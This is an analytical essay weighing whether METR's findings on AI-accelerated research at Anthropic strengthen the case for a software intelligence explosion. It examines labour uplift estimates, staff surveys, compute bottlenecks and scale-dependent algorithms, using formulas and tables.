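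AI already does some of the work in AI research, so the exponents affect the pace of progress before full automation as well as after it. If METR's findings persuade someone that *a* is higher than they thought, they should expect full automation sooner, because each new model contributes more to the next one. They should also think it more likely that *a* × *s* × λ exceeds *b*. The same holds for a higher estimate of *s* or λ, or a lower estimate of *b*. So Davidson is right that the same evidence can support both conclusions, as long as the exponents stay roughly the same after AI takes over the research.

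How much the evidence raises the odds of an explosion depends on what someone already believed about *r*. A person who thinks *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.3 gives an explosion a 37.5% chance. If new evidence shifts the whole range up by 0.1, the chance rises to 50%. Someone who was confident that *r* was about 0.5 could accept the same shift and still consider an explosion very unlikely.

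To raise *a*, the evidence has to show that labour grows faster as models improve, not just that AI supplies more labour than expected at today's scores. For example, if a company doubled its AI agents' output at every level of capability by organising them better, progress would be faster from then on, but each further improvement in software would add the same percentage of labour as before. Davidson avoids this problem in principle by comparing the growth in labour with the growth in ECI over the same period. In practice, a one-time improvement in how people use AI would look much the same as a higher *a* over a single year.

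### Evidence only for shorter timelines

A sudden increase in the supply of chips is the clearest example. In the model, doubling experiment compute once makes software progress about 37% faster, and full automation arrives sooner. But none of the exponents change, so if growth was going to slow by 3% per doubling of *S*, it still will, from a faster starting pace.

In his first version, Davidson wrote that anyone who accepted that progress was faster had to raise their estimate of at least one stage. His revised version makes an exception if hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly. The correction is important because Tadepalli argues that growth in experiment compute explains much of what METR observed.

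If compute keeps growing, however, it can make software progress accelerate, not just raise its pace once. In the worked example with *a* = 1, software progress would speed up instead of slowing down if experiment compute grew at more than a ninth of the rate of software. If software were doubling five times a year, compute would need to double only about every 22 months. The acceleration would stop once software was growing nine times as fast as compute, so this isn't the self-sustaining explosion Davidson asks about. But it shows how demanding the fixed-compute test is for a loop just short of the threshold.

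One-time gains from a new method are harder to classify. In the LessWrong version, Davidson gave reinforcement learning as an example of progress becoming easier, and counted this as evidence that research effort produces more progress than expected. That is reasonable if methods this good keep appearing, because they are then part of the normal return on research. If reinforcement learning was rare luck, it brought full automation closer but is little evidence about how much progress the next doubling of effort will produce. The revised version omits the example but makes the same argument.

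People can also discover that AI is further along than they thought. Greenblatt wrote in April that if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, there would be two reasons to shorten timelines. AI would be providing more acceleration at a given level of capability, and current models would be closer to the major milestones. Greenblatt's timelines would have shortened mostly for the second reason. Being closer to full automation does little to strengthen the loop, since it doesn't mean that each later gain in capability supplies more labour.

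Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that *r* must eventually fall as software approaches the limit of what fixed hardware can do. The sooner full automation arrives, the less *r* will have fallen, so shorter timelines indirectly make an explosion more likely, whatever shortens them. This is most convincing when more chips bring the date forward, because AI then reaches full automation with less advanced software and more improvements left to find. It is less convincing when the cause is a lucky discovery, which uses up some of those improvements. In either case, the effect may be small if the limit is far away.

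Evidence about that limit could also make an explosion more likely without shortening timelines. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit lies just above the first AI that can do all the research. They expect companies to train that AI with far more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning are possible. If they are right, the loop can go further after full automation, but full automation doesn't come sooner.

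## Stage 1: how much research labour a more capable model supplies

Davidson changed his view most about the first stage of the loop, in which models with higher ECI scores supply more research labour. He writes that quality-adjusted labour grew quickly while scores rose by about as much as they had previously risen in two years. He would have expected so much extra labour to require a far bigger rise in scores, so he now considers this stage "much stronger" than he used to.

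The update is about labour per point on the index, not labour per year. Suppose someone had expected 29 points, about two years of progress at the old pace, to double Anthropic's research labour, but labour quadrupled instead. Each point would then add twice as many doublings of labour as expected, and the exponent *a* in the model above would be twice as high. The doubling and quadrupling are invented, because neither of Davidson's posts gives how much labour he thinks Anthropic gained or how much he had expected. In the LessWrong version, Davidson wrote only that a "moderate" increase in ECI had led to a "big" increase in labour.

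### Labour inferred from faster progress

METR measured how fast Anthropic's scores rose and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Neither figure measures labour, so people mostly infer it from the acceleration. They reason that AI probably caused the faster progress, so it must be supplying enough labour to explain it.

Cotra reasons that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, but growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so better methods must account for the whole speed-up. If training compute accounted for a third of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If it accounted for half, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

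Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives an uplift of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to make up for this, but the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to sustain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

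A claim of tenfold uplift is extraordinary, because AI would have to be as useful as giving every researcher ten days of working time for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research tenfold however many people it hired.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a similar earlier calculation, in which Tadepalli put a sevenfold uplift into Greenblatt's formula for labour and experiment compute and found that AI would speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times. This is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's estimates. However, the formula alone gives a speed-up of about 2.3 for a sevenfold uplift, so Tadepalli presumably also allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Without such an allowance, a speed-up of 1.7 requires an uplift of only 3.7.

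The required uplift also depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to experiments. This table gives the uplift that the formula requires, without diminishing returns, for Greenblatt's central labour exponent of 0.55 and for the two alternatives that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible:

| Speed-up of overall progress from AI | Uplift if exponent is 0.3 | Uplift if exponent is 0.55 | Uplift if exponent is 0.7 |
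|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 | 11 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The top row roughly corresponds to METR's estimate of a 1.4-fold acceleration, which includes all developers, if AI caused 80% of that acceleration. In that case, Anthropic's index would still have risen about 29 points, but the inferred labour would only have doubled.

### Why the inference can't separate the stages

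Within each row of the table, all three uplifts have exactly the same effect on research effort. To explain the same speed-up, someone who thinks experiments matter a great deal will infer an elevenfold uplift that does little for progress for its size, while someone who thinks they matter less will infer a 2.8-fold uplift that does a lot.

In symbols, suppose AI makes software progress *g* times as fast over a period in which software improves by a factor of *k*. Labour must then have risen by a factor of $g^{1/s}$, which gives

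$$a = \frac{\ln g}{s \ln k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \times s = \frac{\ln g}{\ln k}$$

The labour exponent *s* cancels out of the product, so Anthropic's pace is evidence about the combined strength of stages 1 and 2, but it can't show how much each contributes. To support his verdicts of "much stronger" for stage 1 and "slightly stronger" for stage 2, Davidson needs either a separate measurement of labour or a prior opinion about how much experiments matter.

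This is less damaging to his overall conclusion than it may seem, because the condition for accelerating progress also depends on the product. But the inferred labour can't count as evidence in addition to the faster progress. If METR is wrong about why progress sped up, for instance because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more experiment compute, most of the inferred labour disappears.

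### What Anthropic's staff reported

The most direct evidence from inside Anthropic comes from informal Slack polls. According to Tadepalli, staff picked an emoji to show how much the newest model sped them up, and the answers reached twelvefold in October 2026. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. The match is weak confirmation, though, because the calculation could have produced anything from about twofold to twentyfold under assumptions that Greenblatt takes seriously.

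METR gives the polls little weight. When it criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey, it said it had found in its own research that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Tadepalli suspects that the format matters too. People who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. Tadepalli also reviewed METR's report in eight hours, a job that would probably have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speed-up, but only for one burst of work that happened to suit AI.

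A researcher can also give an honest answer to a narrower question. Suppose coding takes half of someone's week, AI makes it 12 times as fast, and nothing else changes. The whole job is then

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

times as fast. Someone thinking mainly of the coding would truthfully report a factor of 12, but Cotra's calculation needs a factor of ten for everything the researcher does.

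In a May survey by METR (2026) on how AI tools had changed people's work, the median answers were that they worked three times as fast but that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR expects speedups to overstate gains in value. One likely reason is that people use AI for many jobs they would not have bothered to do by hand.

The survey's most useful result for stage 1 may be the change over time. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, so the multiplier grew by a factor of about 1.5 in a year. If respondents exaggerated both answers by the same factor, this growth figure is unaffected. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR found tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers.

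### What a company would give up to keep its models

On 22 November, Tadepalli argued against his own sevenfold figure. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its frontier models. He calls these numbers "truly staggering" and suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

The compute figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. A sevenfold uplift multiplies software progress by $7^{0.55}$, or about 2.9. For a cut in compute to do equal damage, compute to the power of 0.45 must fall by the same factor, which leaves about 9% of it. The figure for researchers matches an additional assumption, that the benefit of hiring grows only with the square root of headcount. It would then take 49 times as many people to match everyone working seven times as fast, so a company could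 lose all but one researcher in 49. Other values of uplift give these trades:

| Uplift | Researchers it would give up | Experiment compute it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 3.7 | 93% | 80% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

Even a twofold uplift implies that a company would rather lose three quarters of its researchers than its AI. Most people who say that AI has doubled their productivity probably don't mean anything so drastic. They may be overstating the uplift, or they may be bad at imagining the trade, so the strangeness of the 98% figure is only weak evidence about whether it is right.

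Greenblatt also trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and losing 98% of researchers is a fiftyfold cut. The few remaining people would also have to direct all of the company's AI. Cutting compute by 91% is an elevenfold change, which is within that range, so the compute half of the objection is stronger.

OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. Tadepalli reports that, to have frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, the typical (median) respondent was willing to lose 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. On the same assumptions as before, these answers convert to

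$$0.7^{-0.45/0.55} \approx 1.34 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6^{-1/2} \approx 1.29$$

Tadepalli rounds both to an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true uplift to be higher, but not by much.

The agreement between the two answers is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.3, the answer about compute converts to an uplift of 2.3, while the answer about headcount still gives 1.3. If ten times as many researchers were worth ten times the speed, the answer about headcount would give 1.7.

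#### Different baselines

The sevenfold and 1.3-fold figures use different baselines. Anthropic's polls presumably compare the latest model with working without AI, whereas OpenAI's question compares frontier AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that was already useful for coding. Total uplift is GPT-5.2's uplift over no AI multiplied by the newer models' uplift over GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, and newer models multiplied that speed by 1.3, the total uplift would be about 2.

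This explains some, but not most, of the gap between the two figures. For OpenAI's answers to fit a total uplift of seven, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make researchers more than five times as fast. That is hard to believe, since even in METR's 2026 survey the median respondent reported working only three times as fast with AI.

OpenAI's baseline suits Davidson's argument better. Stage 1 is about the labour added since METR's baseline period, when Anthropic's researchers already had AI assistants, and GPT-5.2 came out only about two months after that period ended. But GPT-5.2 was better than nearly everything researchers had used before, so the baseline is slightly too demanding, and the increase since METR's baseline period is probably larger than 1.3.

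There are other reasons to doubt that 1.3 applies to Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers were judging different models at a different company. A median gives no extra weight to the researchers who gain the most, though they may be responsible for much of the additional progress. A team that is always short of chips may refuse to give up a large share of them even for a worthwhile trade. I would treat 1.3 as a reason to doubt the sevenfold figure rather than an estimate of Anthropic's uplift.

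### What METR found when it timed people

METR's best-known experiment is the main reason to distrust self-reports. Between February and June 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

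So people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping. But participants in that trial were off by a factor of about one and a half. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, a reported twelvefold uplift would still be eightfold. The trial makes the polls much less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the true figure is near 1.3, and the tools have improved enormously since then.

METR started a larger study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now seemed to reduce task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals included no effect. By then the design had stopped working well. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One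 participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, because the missing tasks and developers were likely those that AI helped most. But the study provided only very weak evidence about how much larger.

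Other methods give higher numbers. In a February note, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. A report of a twelvefold gain is therefore not absurd for the tasks people choose to give to AI, but it is much less credible for all their work, which includes tasks they still do without it.

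The most relevant experiment so far appeared on 30 November, after both of Davidson's posts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

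This design avoids most of the problems with the earlier trials. Nobody has to work without AI, participants can't pick the tasks that suit them, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. It also measures roughly what stage 1 covers, the labour gained by moving from one model to a better one. Like OpenAI's survey, it leaves out what the older model already contributed.

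Making a script run faster has a clear measure of success, which suits AI unusually well, so someone who does this 1.8 times as fast may gain much less when deciding which experiments to run. But both models came out in the first half of 2026, so the comparison covers only part of the improvement over METR's full year. Two steps of this size would give an uplift of 3.2 on such tasks, close to the 3.7 in the table above, though nobody has shown that the year included two such steps or that other research tasks benefited equally.

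### How much of "much stronger" survives

The evidence also has to be surprising. If Greenblatt's earlier forecast of a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up refers to overall progress, it converts to an uplift of about 1.4 to 2. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 requires an uplift of 3.7, which would be a large surprise. But Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 for the speed-up. Someone who believed this would already have expected an uplift of about 2.8 or more, and would need to change their mind much less.

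The experiments and surveys alone aren't very surprising, because their results lie within or just below the range that Greenblatt's forecast implies. OpenAI's researchers gave answers that imply an uplift of about 1.3, METR's respondents reported about 1.5 times more value from AI in a year, and the fixed task gave 1.8. Each misses some of the gain at Anthropic, so an uplift of 2 to 4 since late 2025 seems more plausible to me than 1.3. But the "much stronger" claim requires an uplift in the upper part of that range, and the main reason to believe it is that high is METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration.

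Another possible explanation for the extra labour is that the models improved more than their scores did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in their November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. If the index missed some of Anthropic's improvement, the extra labour required more capability than Davidson thinks, and stage 1 is weaker than it looks. Rapid improvement is a good reason to expect automation sooner, but it strengthens this stage only if labour rises even faster.

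Against this, Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, takes the large uplift in METR's report as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics than like running a business. Linch notes that current models solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't yet run a medium-sized internet business on their own. If AI research is more like mathematics, a rise in benchmark scores would supply more research labour than people had assumed, as Davidson argues. But Linch's argument also relies on the large uplift estimates, so Tadepalli's objection weakens it too.

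I think "stronger" is still justified, but "much stronger" is doubtful. It is also unclear how well today's relationship between scores and labour will hold. In the coding example, even infinitely fast coding would make the whole job only twice as fast, so further gains in coding would soon add very little labour. Once AI could also choose experiments and interpret results, the same rise in scores might add much more. Davidson's argument depends on how much labour higher scores add after AI has taken over those tasks, but the current uplift is mostly among people who still do them themselves.

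## Stage 2: whether limited compute holds back the extra labour

Extra labour speeds up AI progress only if the company can test the resulting ideas. If AI agents propose a thousand changes to a training method in a week and the company has enough chips to test only fifty, most have to wait, however good they are. Davidson's second stage is this step from research labour to research effort, and METR's report changed his view of it much less than his view of the first stage.

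### The strong view and the moderate view

On the strong view, progress can go only as fast as whichever input doesn't speed up. Davidson applies this to AI research in a footnote to the LessWrong version, where he says that if labour accelerates and compute doesn't, the extra labour won't make much difference. Even if a company automated all its researchers, progress would barely speed up until its compute also began to grow faster.

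On the moderate view, extra labour helps a lot at first, but limited compute caps the speed-up. Davidson finds this more plausible, with a cap at several times today's pace. Progress could then become much faster after full automation but stop accelerating well before superintelligence.

### Why economists expect a bottleneck

Economists ask how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant can replace some waiters with tablets, but extra waiters don't help if the kitchen has only one stove. Research may be more like the second case. Tadepalli points out that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and that the chips are wasted if there are no good ideas to test.

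The usual formula for this has a constant "elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$\text{effort} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{labour}^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{compute}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

ρ (rho) measures how well the inputs replace each other. At ρ = 1, a unit of labour is a perfect substitute for a unit of compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the form Greenblatt uses, here with both exponents at 0.5. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one matters more and more.

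A negative ρ also limits how much extra labour can speed up progress. As labour grows without limit, its term in the brackets approaches zero, leaving only the compute term. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the exact figure is 2⁵, or 32.

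This table gives the speed-up in software progress when labour rises and compute stays fixed:

| Labour multiplied by | ρ near 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 4 | 2 |

The last column is close to the strong view, and more negative values would lower the ceiling further, towards no speed-up. The two middle columns are versions of the moderate view. The columns are nearly the same in the first two rows, although their ceilings range from 2 to infinity.

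Forethought quotes Epoch AI's version of the argument against an explosion, which is that labour and compute are complements, so better software can drive an acceleration only until compute becomes the constraint. But this argument needs ρ to be clearly negative, and the direct evidence for that is thin. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model implied that labour and compute are substitutes. The same data implied that they are complements when the model was changed to allow, reasonably, for the growing size of frontier models, which means that a realistic experiment needs more compute.

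In other models, the bottleneck is an assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute spills over into better algorithms. They note that this rules out an explosion driven by software alone. METR's time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates for years, which supports this model. However, labour was growing steadily too, so this is weak evidence about what happens when AI makes labour grow much faster than compute.

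### What a twofold speed-up counts against

During the period METR's report covers, progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in pace, while growth in training compute didn't speed up. METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration. On the strong view, extra labour should have achieved very little without faster growth in compute, so Davidson takes the finding as evidence against that view. He doesn't count it against the moderate view, because someone who expects progress to top out at several times today's pace would also have expected it to double along the way.

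The table supports this reasoning, but the margin is small. If AI alone made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and training compute supplied a third of earlier progress, software must have improved about 2.05 times as fast as before. That is slightly more than any amount of extra labour could achieve if ρ = −1. With ρ = −0.5, a labour uplift of about 6.3 would be enough, and with ρ = −0.2, about 4.7. But if METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, software progress sped up only about 1.48 times, which a labour uplift of 2.8 could produce even with ρ = −1.

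The inference also needs evidence that labour rose, separate from the faster progress that the extra labour is supposed to explain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the uplift from coding agents using Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa found a more than twofold uplift under each of several standard economic models. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and Anthropic doubts that productivity rose as much as the amount of code. Still, the estimate makes it harder to argue that labour hardly changed.

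How far this should move someone depends on how seriously they took the strong view. Suppose a person gave 10% to the strong view, 50% to the moderate view and 40% to there being no serious bottleneck. Dropping the strong view would raise their probability of no serious bottleneck only from 40% to 44%. For an economist who started with 60% on the strong view, 25% on the moderate view and 15% on no serious bottleneck, that probability would rise from 15% to 37.5%. Davidson had always thought the later bottlenecks more plausible, so a minor update was appropriate for him.

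### How Davidson revised the claim

Davidson was more confident at first. In the LessWrong version, he wrote that the speed-up "rules out" strong bottleneck views that he had seen economists endorse, and he called the second stage "stronger than I thought" in his summary. In the newsletter six days later, he wrote that the finding only "counts against" the most extreme view, and he called the stage "slightly stronger". He also changed his description of compute bottlenecks from "still plausible" to "still very plausible".

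The new summary fits Davidson's argument better. In the first version, he had already described the update on this stage as minor, which was hard to reconcile with the word "stronger" in the summary a few paragraphs later.

Davidson also narrowed the factual claims behind his inference. He first wrote that "compute growth hasn't accelerated, only labour", and attributed the whole doubling to labour. He later wrote that growth in *training* compute hadn't sped up, and that METR guessed the acceleration was mostly due to AI. The first correction exposes a gap in his argument that he didn't close.

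### Training compute is the wrong input

The possible bottleneck is a shortage of compute for experiments, but METR's confident finding is about the compute that went into training models. Denain and Wu explain for Epoch AI that before the final training run, companies also use compute to run experiments at various sizes, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

Training compute and compute for experiments can grow at different rates. For example, a company might have 100 units of compute and use 40 to train its models, 20 for experiments and 40 to serve customers. Until now each use has tripled every year. The next year the company has 300 units and again triples its training compute, to 120, but it only doubles the compute for customers, to 80. That leaves 100 units for experiments, five times as many as the year before. Someone who looked only at training compute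 would see no change in the trend.

If something like this happened at Anthropic, even the strongest bottleneck view would predict faster progress, because both inputs to research sped up together. Tadepalli argues that the company had a strong incentive to expand its experiments as its researchers became more productive. Davidson allows for faster growth in experiment compute when he discusses stage 3, but doesn't apply the same exception to stage 2, where it weakens his argument more. Without data on experiments, METR's finding is weak evidence against the strong view, so even "slightly stronger" overstates the case a little.

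Anthropic could fill this gap. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. One snapshot can't show whether growth has accelerated, but quarterly figures since early 2024, with experiments separate from training runs, would come close to a direct test.

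### How the loop could weaken later

Suppose Davidson is right that labour caused most of the speed-up. Compute could still stop an explosion later. In the stronger loop of the worked example, where the labour exponent *s* was 0.55, growth in software accelerated by about 17% per doubling. But if compute becomes scarce relative to labour, each additional unit of labour adds less, and *s* falls. At *s* = 0.3,

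$$a s \lambda - b = 1.5 \times 0.3 \times 1 - 0.6 = -0.15$$

and growth slows by about 10% each time software doubles. The loop drops below the threshold once *s* is less than 0.4.

The formula with ρ gives an idea of how soon this could happen. If compute is fixed and the labour exponent starts at 0.55 under full automation, with ρ = −0.2, the exponent falls to 0.4 when labour has risen about 21-fold, after nearly three doublings of software. At that point software is improving only about 25% faster than at the start, and the pace of improvement falls from then on. With ρ = −0.5, the acceleration ends when labour has risen 3.4-fold, and the pace peaks at about 10% above where it began. So even with a ceiling of thirtyfold, the acceleration can end long before the ceiling is near, because extra labour has to make up for ideas getting harder to find as well as for the shortage of chips.

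There is a good reply to this. Better software also makes experiments cheaper. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the operations, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. On the same invented numbers, if useful experiment compute doubles whenever software does, the exponent on *S* at *s* = 0.3 rises from −0.15 to 0.55, and growth accelerates strongly. (Anyone who fitted *b* to past data on this assumption would get a higher value, which would cancel some of the gain.)

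The reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that need less compute over time, but it fails if they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of these tests.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some improvements show little benefit in a small experiment. Forethought calls an algorithm "scale-dependent" if its advantage over older methods grows with the compute used in training. It measures that advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, another name for a compute multiplier. A scale-independent method might give a gain of two whether the training run is small or large.

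The best evidence comes from pretraining, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws on a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer's gain was sixfold at about 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, and the paper extrapolates to about 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. A later rule for balancing model size against training data made almost no difference at 10²⁰ operations but gives a gain of roughly tenfold or more at frontier scale.

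The paper estimated that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, given how much training runs actually grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the same algorithms would have raised it only 155-fold. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and would have doubled about every 13 months without it. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress at constant compute would be much slower in a period without a discovery of that size.

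This matters because Davidson is asking about an explosion with compute held fixed. Researchers estimate *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of research, from years in which training runs kept getting bigger. If part of the measured progress came from old discoveries becoming more valuable at larger scale, the estimate is too high for when scale has stopped growing. METR's findings don't help here, because if Anthropic's training compute grew at its usual rate, it was still growing.

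In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but thinks the effect is probably small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the methods they used a short time earlier, so only the growth in compute between the two models can inflate the measured efficiency gain. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, which suggests that efficiency rose by a factor of about 3.3. To remove the bias, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed scale is a factor of 2.5.

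That is much less than the halving in the eight-year comparison, but the growth rate of efficiency in this example still falls by about a quarter. This would lower an *r* of 1.2 to roughly 0.9, turning an explosion into a fizzle. Even a small correction matters here because the earlier estimates are so close to the threshold.

The correction also does not account for methods that nobody would have discovered at the smaller scale. Forethought describes a picture in which each increase in compute makes a new set of possible improvements available. If compute stayed fixed, researchers would exhaust the current set and be unable to reach the next. AI labour could search the current set faster, but that might only exhaust it sooner.

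Yet Forethought also notes that scale dependence can make an explosion more likely. If full automation arrives after training runs have grown enormously, AI researchers could find a large pool of methods that nobody had been able to explore. Past progress at small scale would then be a poor guide to whether later progress will be faster or slower. It is also unclear how much of this applies outside pretraining. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly. Reinforcement learning has probably produced the largest recent gains, so its scale dependence may matter more than that of pretraining, which has been measured better.

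### Twelve months without an obvious obstacle

METR's finding that no significant bottleneck was visible over the next year is the closest thing to direct evidence on these questions. In the first version, Davidson counted it as evidence against the worry about scale. In the second, he said it counts "a little" against that worry, and pointed out that METR wasn't confident and that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

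"A little" seems right, because on the moderate view we wouldn't expect an obstacle that soon. If ρ = −0.5, no amount of labour can speed up software progress more than fourfold. Yet if labour rose from four to ten times its original level over the year, software progress would still go from 1.8 to 2.3 times its old pace. A forecaster could correctly report that nothing had prevented further acceleration, even though ten times the labour would have achieved less than half of the possible speed-up and the rest would be very hard to get. And if Anthropic keeps adding chips during that year, the absence of a bottleneck will be little evidence about progress with fixed compute.

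A month after METR's report, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible, since better algorithms can be the main source of progress even if finding them takes huge amounts of compute.

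The first statement helps Davidson in one respect, because if software drives most progress, a loop that improves only software can speed up a larger share of it. Epoch AI's outside estimate also shows rapid software progress, with the training compute needed to reach a given capability falling about sixfold each year. But a larger role for software weakens the test of the strong view. If training compute supplied only a fifth of earlier progress instead of a third, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up would require software to improve just under 1.9 times as fast. That is below the ceiling for ρ = −1, although reaching that speed would take 15 times as much labour.

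Kaplan's second statement fits a moderate bottleneck well, but it doesn't show how much progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. If training runs have also grown more slowly than outsiders thought, scaling up old methods can explain less of the recent progress. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that "most" doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. Those models are at the front of Anthropic's faster trend, so the figure may not apply to the models most relevant to Davidson's argument.

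## Stage 3: how much progress extra research effort buys

In the last stage of the loop, research effort turns into more capable models. Davidson now considers this stage "a bit stronger than I thought", because some recent progress seems to have come more easily than before.

The return to research effort, λ/*b* in the model above, measures the strength of this stage. The return is 1 if software doubles with each sustained doubling of effort, and 2 if it quadruples. Multiplying the return by *a* and *s*, which describe the first two stages, gives *r*, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

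But ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains. People working at the same time also get in each other's way. On the paper's conservative estimate, a hundred times as much effort over one year achieves only as much as speeding up research thirtyfold, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, notes that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

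### Why Davidson raised his estimate

Davidson's original example of easier progress was reinforcement learning. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed to progress in late 2025, which gives his example some support. But Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning was one of those factors. Hiring and experiment compute would also count as non-AI factors, and they add effort instead of making progress easier.

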